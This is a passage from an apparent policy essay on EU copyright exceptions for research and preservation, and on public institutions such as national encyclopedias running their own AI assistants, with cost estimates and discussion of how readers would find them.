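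The European Union has gone further with its 2019 copyright directive, which lets libraries, archives and research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer for scientific research. They may also make preservation copies of works permanently in their collections, and a contract cannot take either right away. Researchers used this kind of analysis in the Craigslist study to search more than 800 newspapers for politicians' names, and they did not need to republish any articles.

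Legal deposit in Denmark and Britain is the closest earlier case, and it shows the limits of a right to copy. Libraries there may copy the web, but few people can see the copies. The European right to preserve also requires a permanent copy, which a library with a two-year e-book licence does not have. Permission is also not enough without a system for making copies. Many of the open-access journals that vanished had licences that allowed anyone to copy them, but no shared system such as LOCKSS was doing so.

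### AI services run by public institutions

Noroozian and colleagues suggest public infrastructure for AI development that is more transparent than commercial systems about how it works and whom it harms. A library, broadcaster or encyclopedia could also run its own assistant on material it has checked. Sweden's national encyclopedia already does this, while Norway's decided that current models invent too many facts.

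Economic theory gives some support to small, specialised services. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and then influence them. In the model, a single global system that updates too quickly can make people's beliefs less accurate in the long run, while systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every environment modelled. The result concerns an idealised population, but it favours an encyclopedia's assistant over one general chatbot for every subject.

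Such a service need not cost much to run, but checking its answers would be expensive. At an invented price of 2 euro cents each, the 2,900 answers a day estimated earlier for Norway's encyclopedia would cost about €21,000 a year, roughly 1% of its 2019 budget. Checking one answer in twenty, at five minutes each, would take 12 hours a day, or more than two of the encyclopedia's 15 editors working full time.

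The Norwegian encyclopedia is the closest earlier case to a public assistant, since it moved from a commercial publisher to universities and public funding. Most of its readers came through Google, and the smaller Allkunne had few readers because people seldom came across it there. A public assistant would also struggle to reach people if most of them ask their questions in a large company's chatbot or search engine. Schools are one way around this because they can choose which service their pupils use, as Norwegian schools did when they allowed the encyclopedia in final exams.
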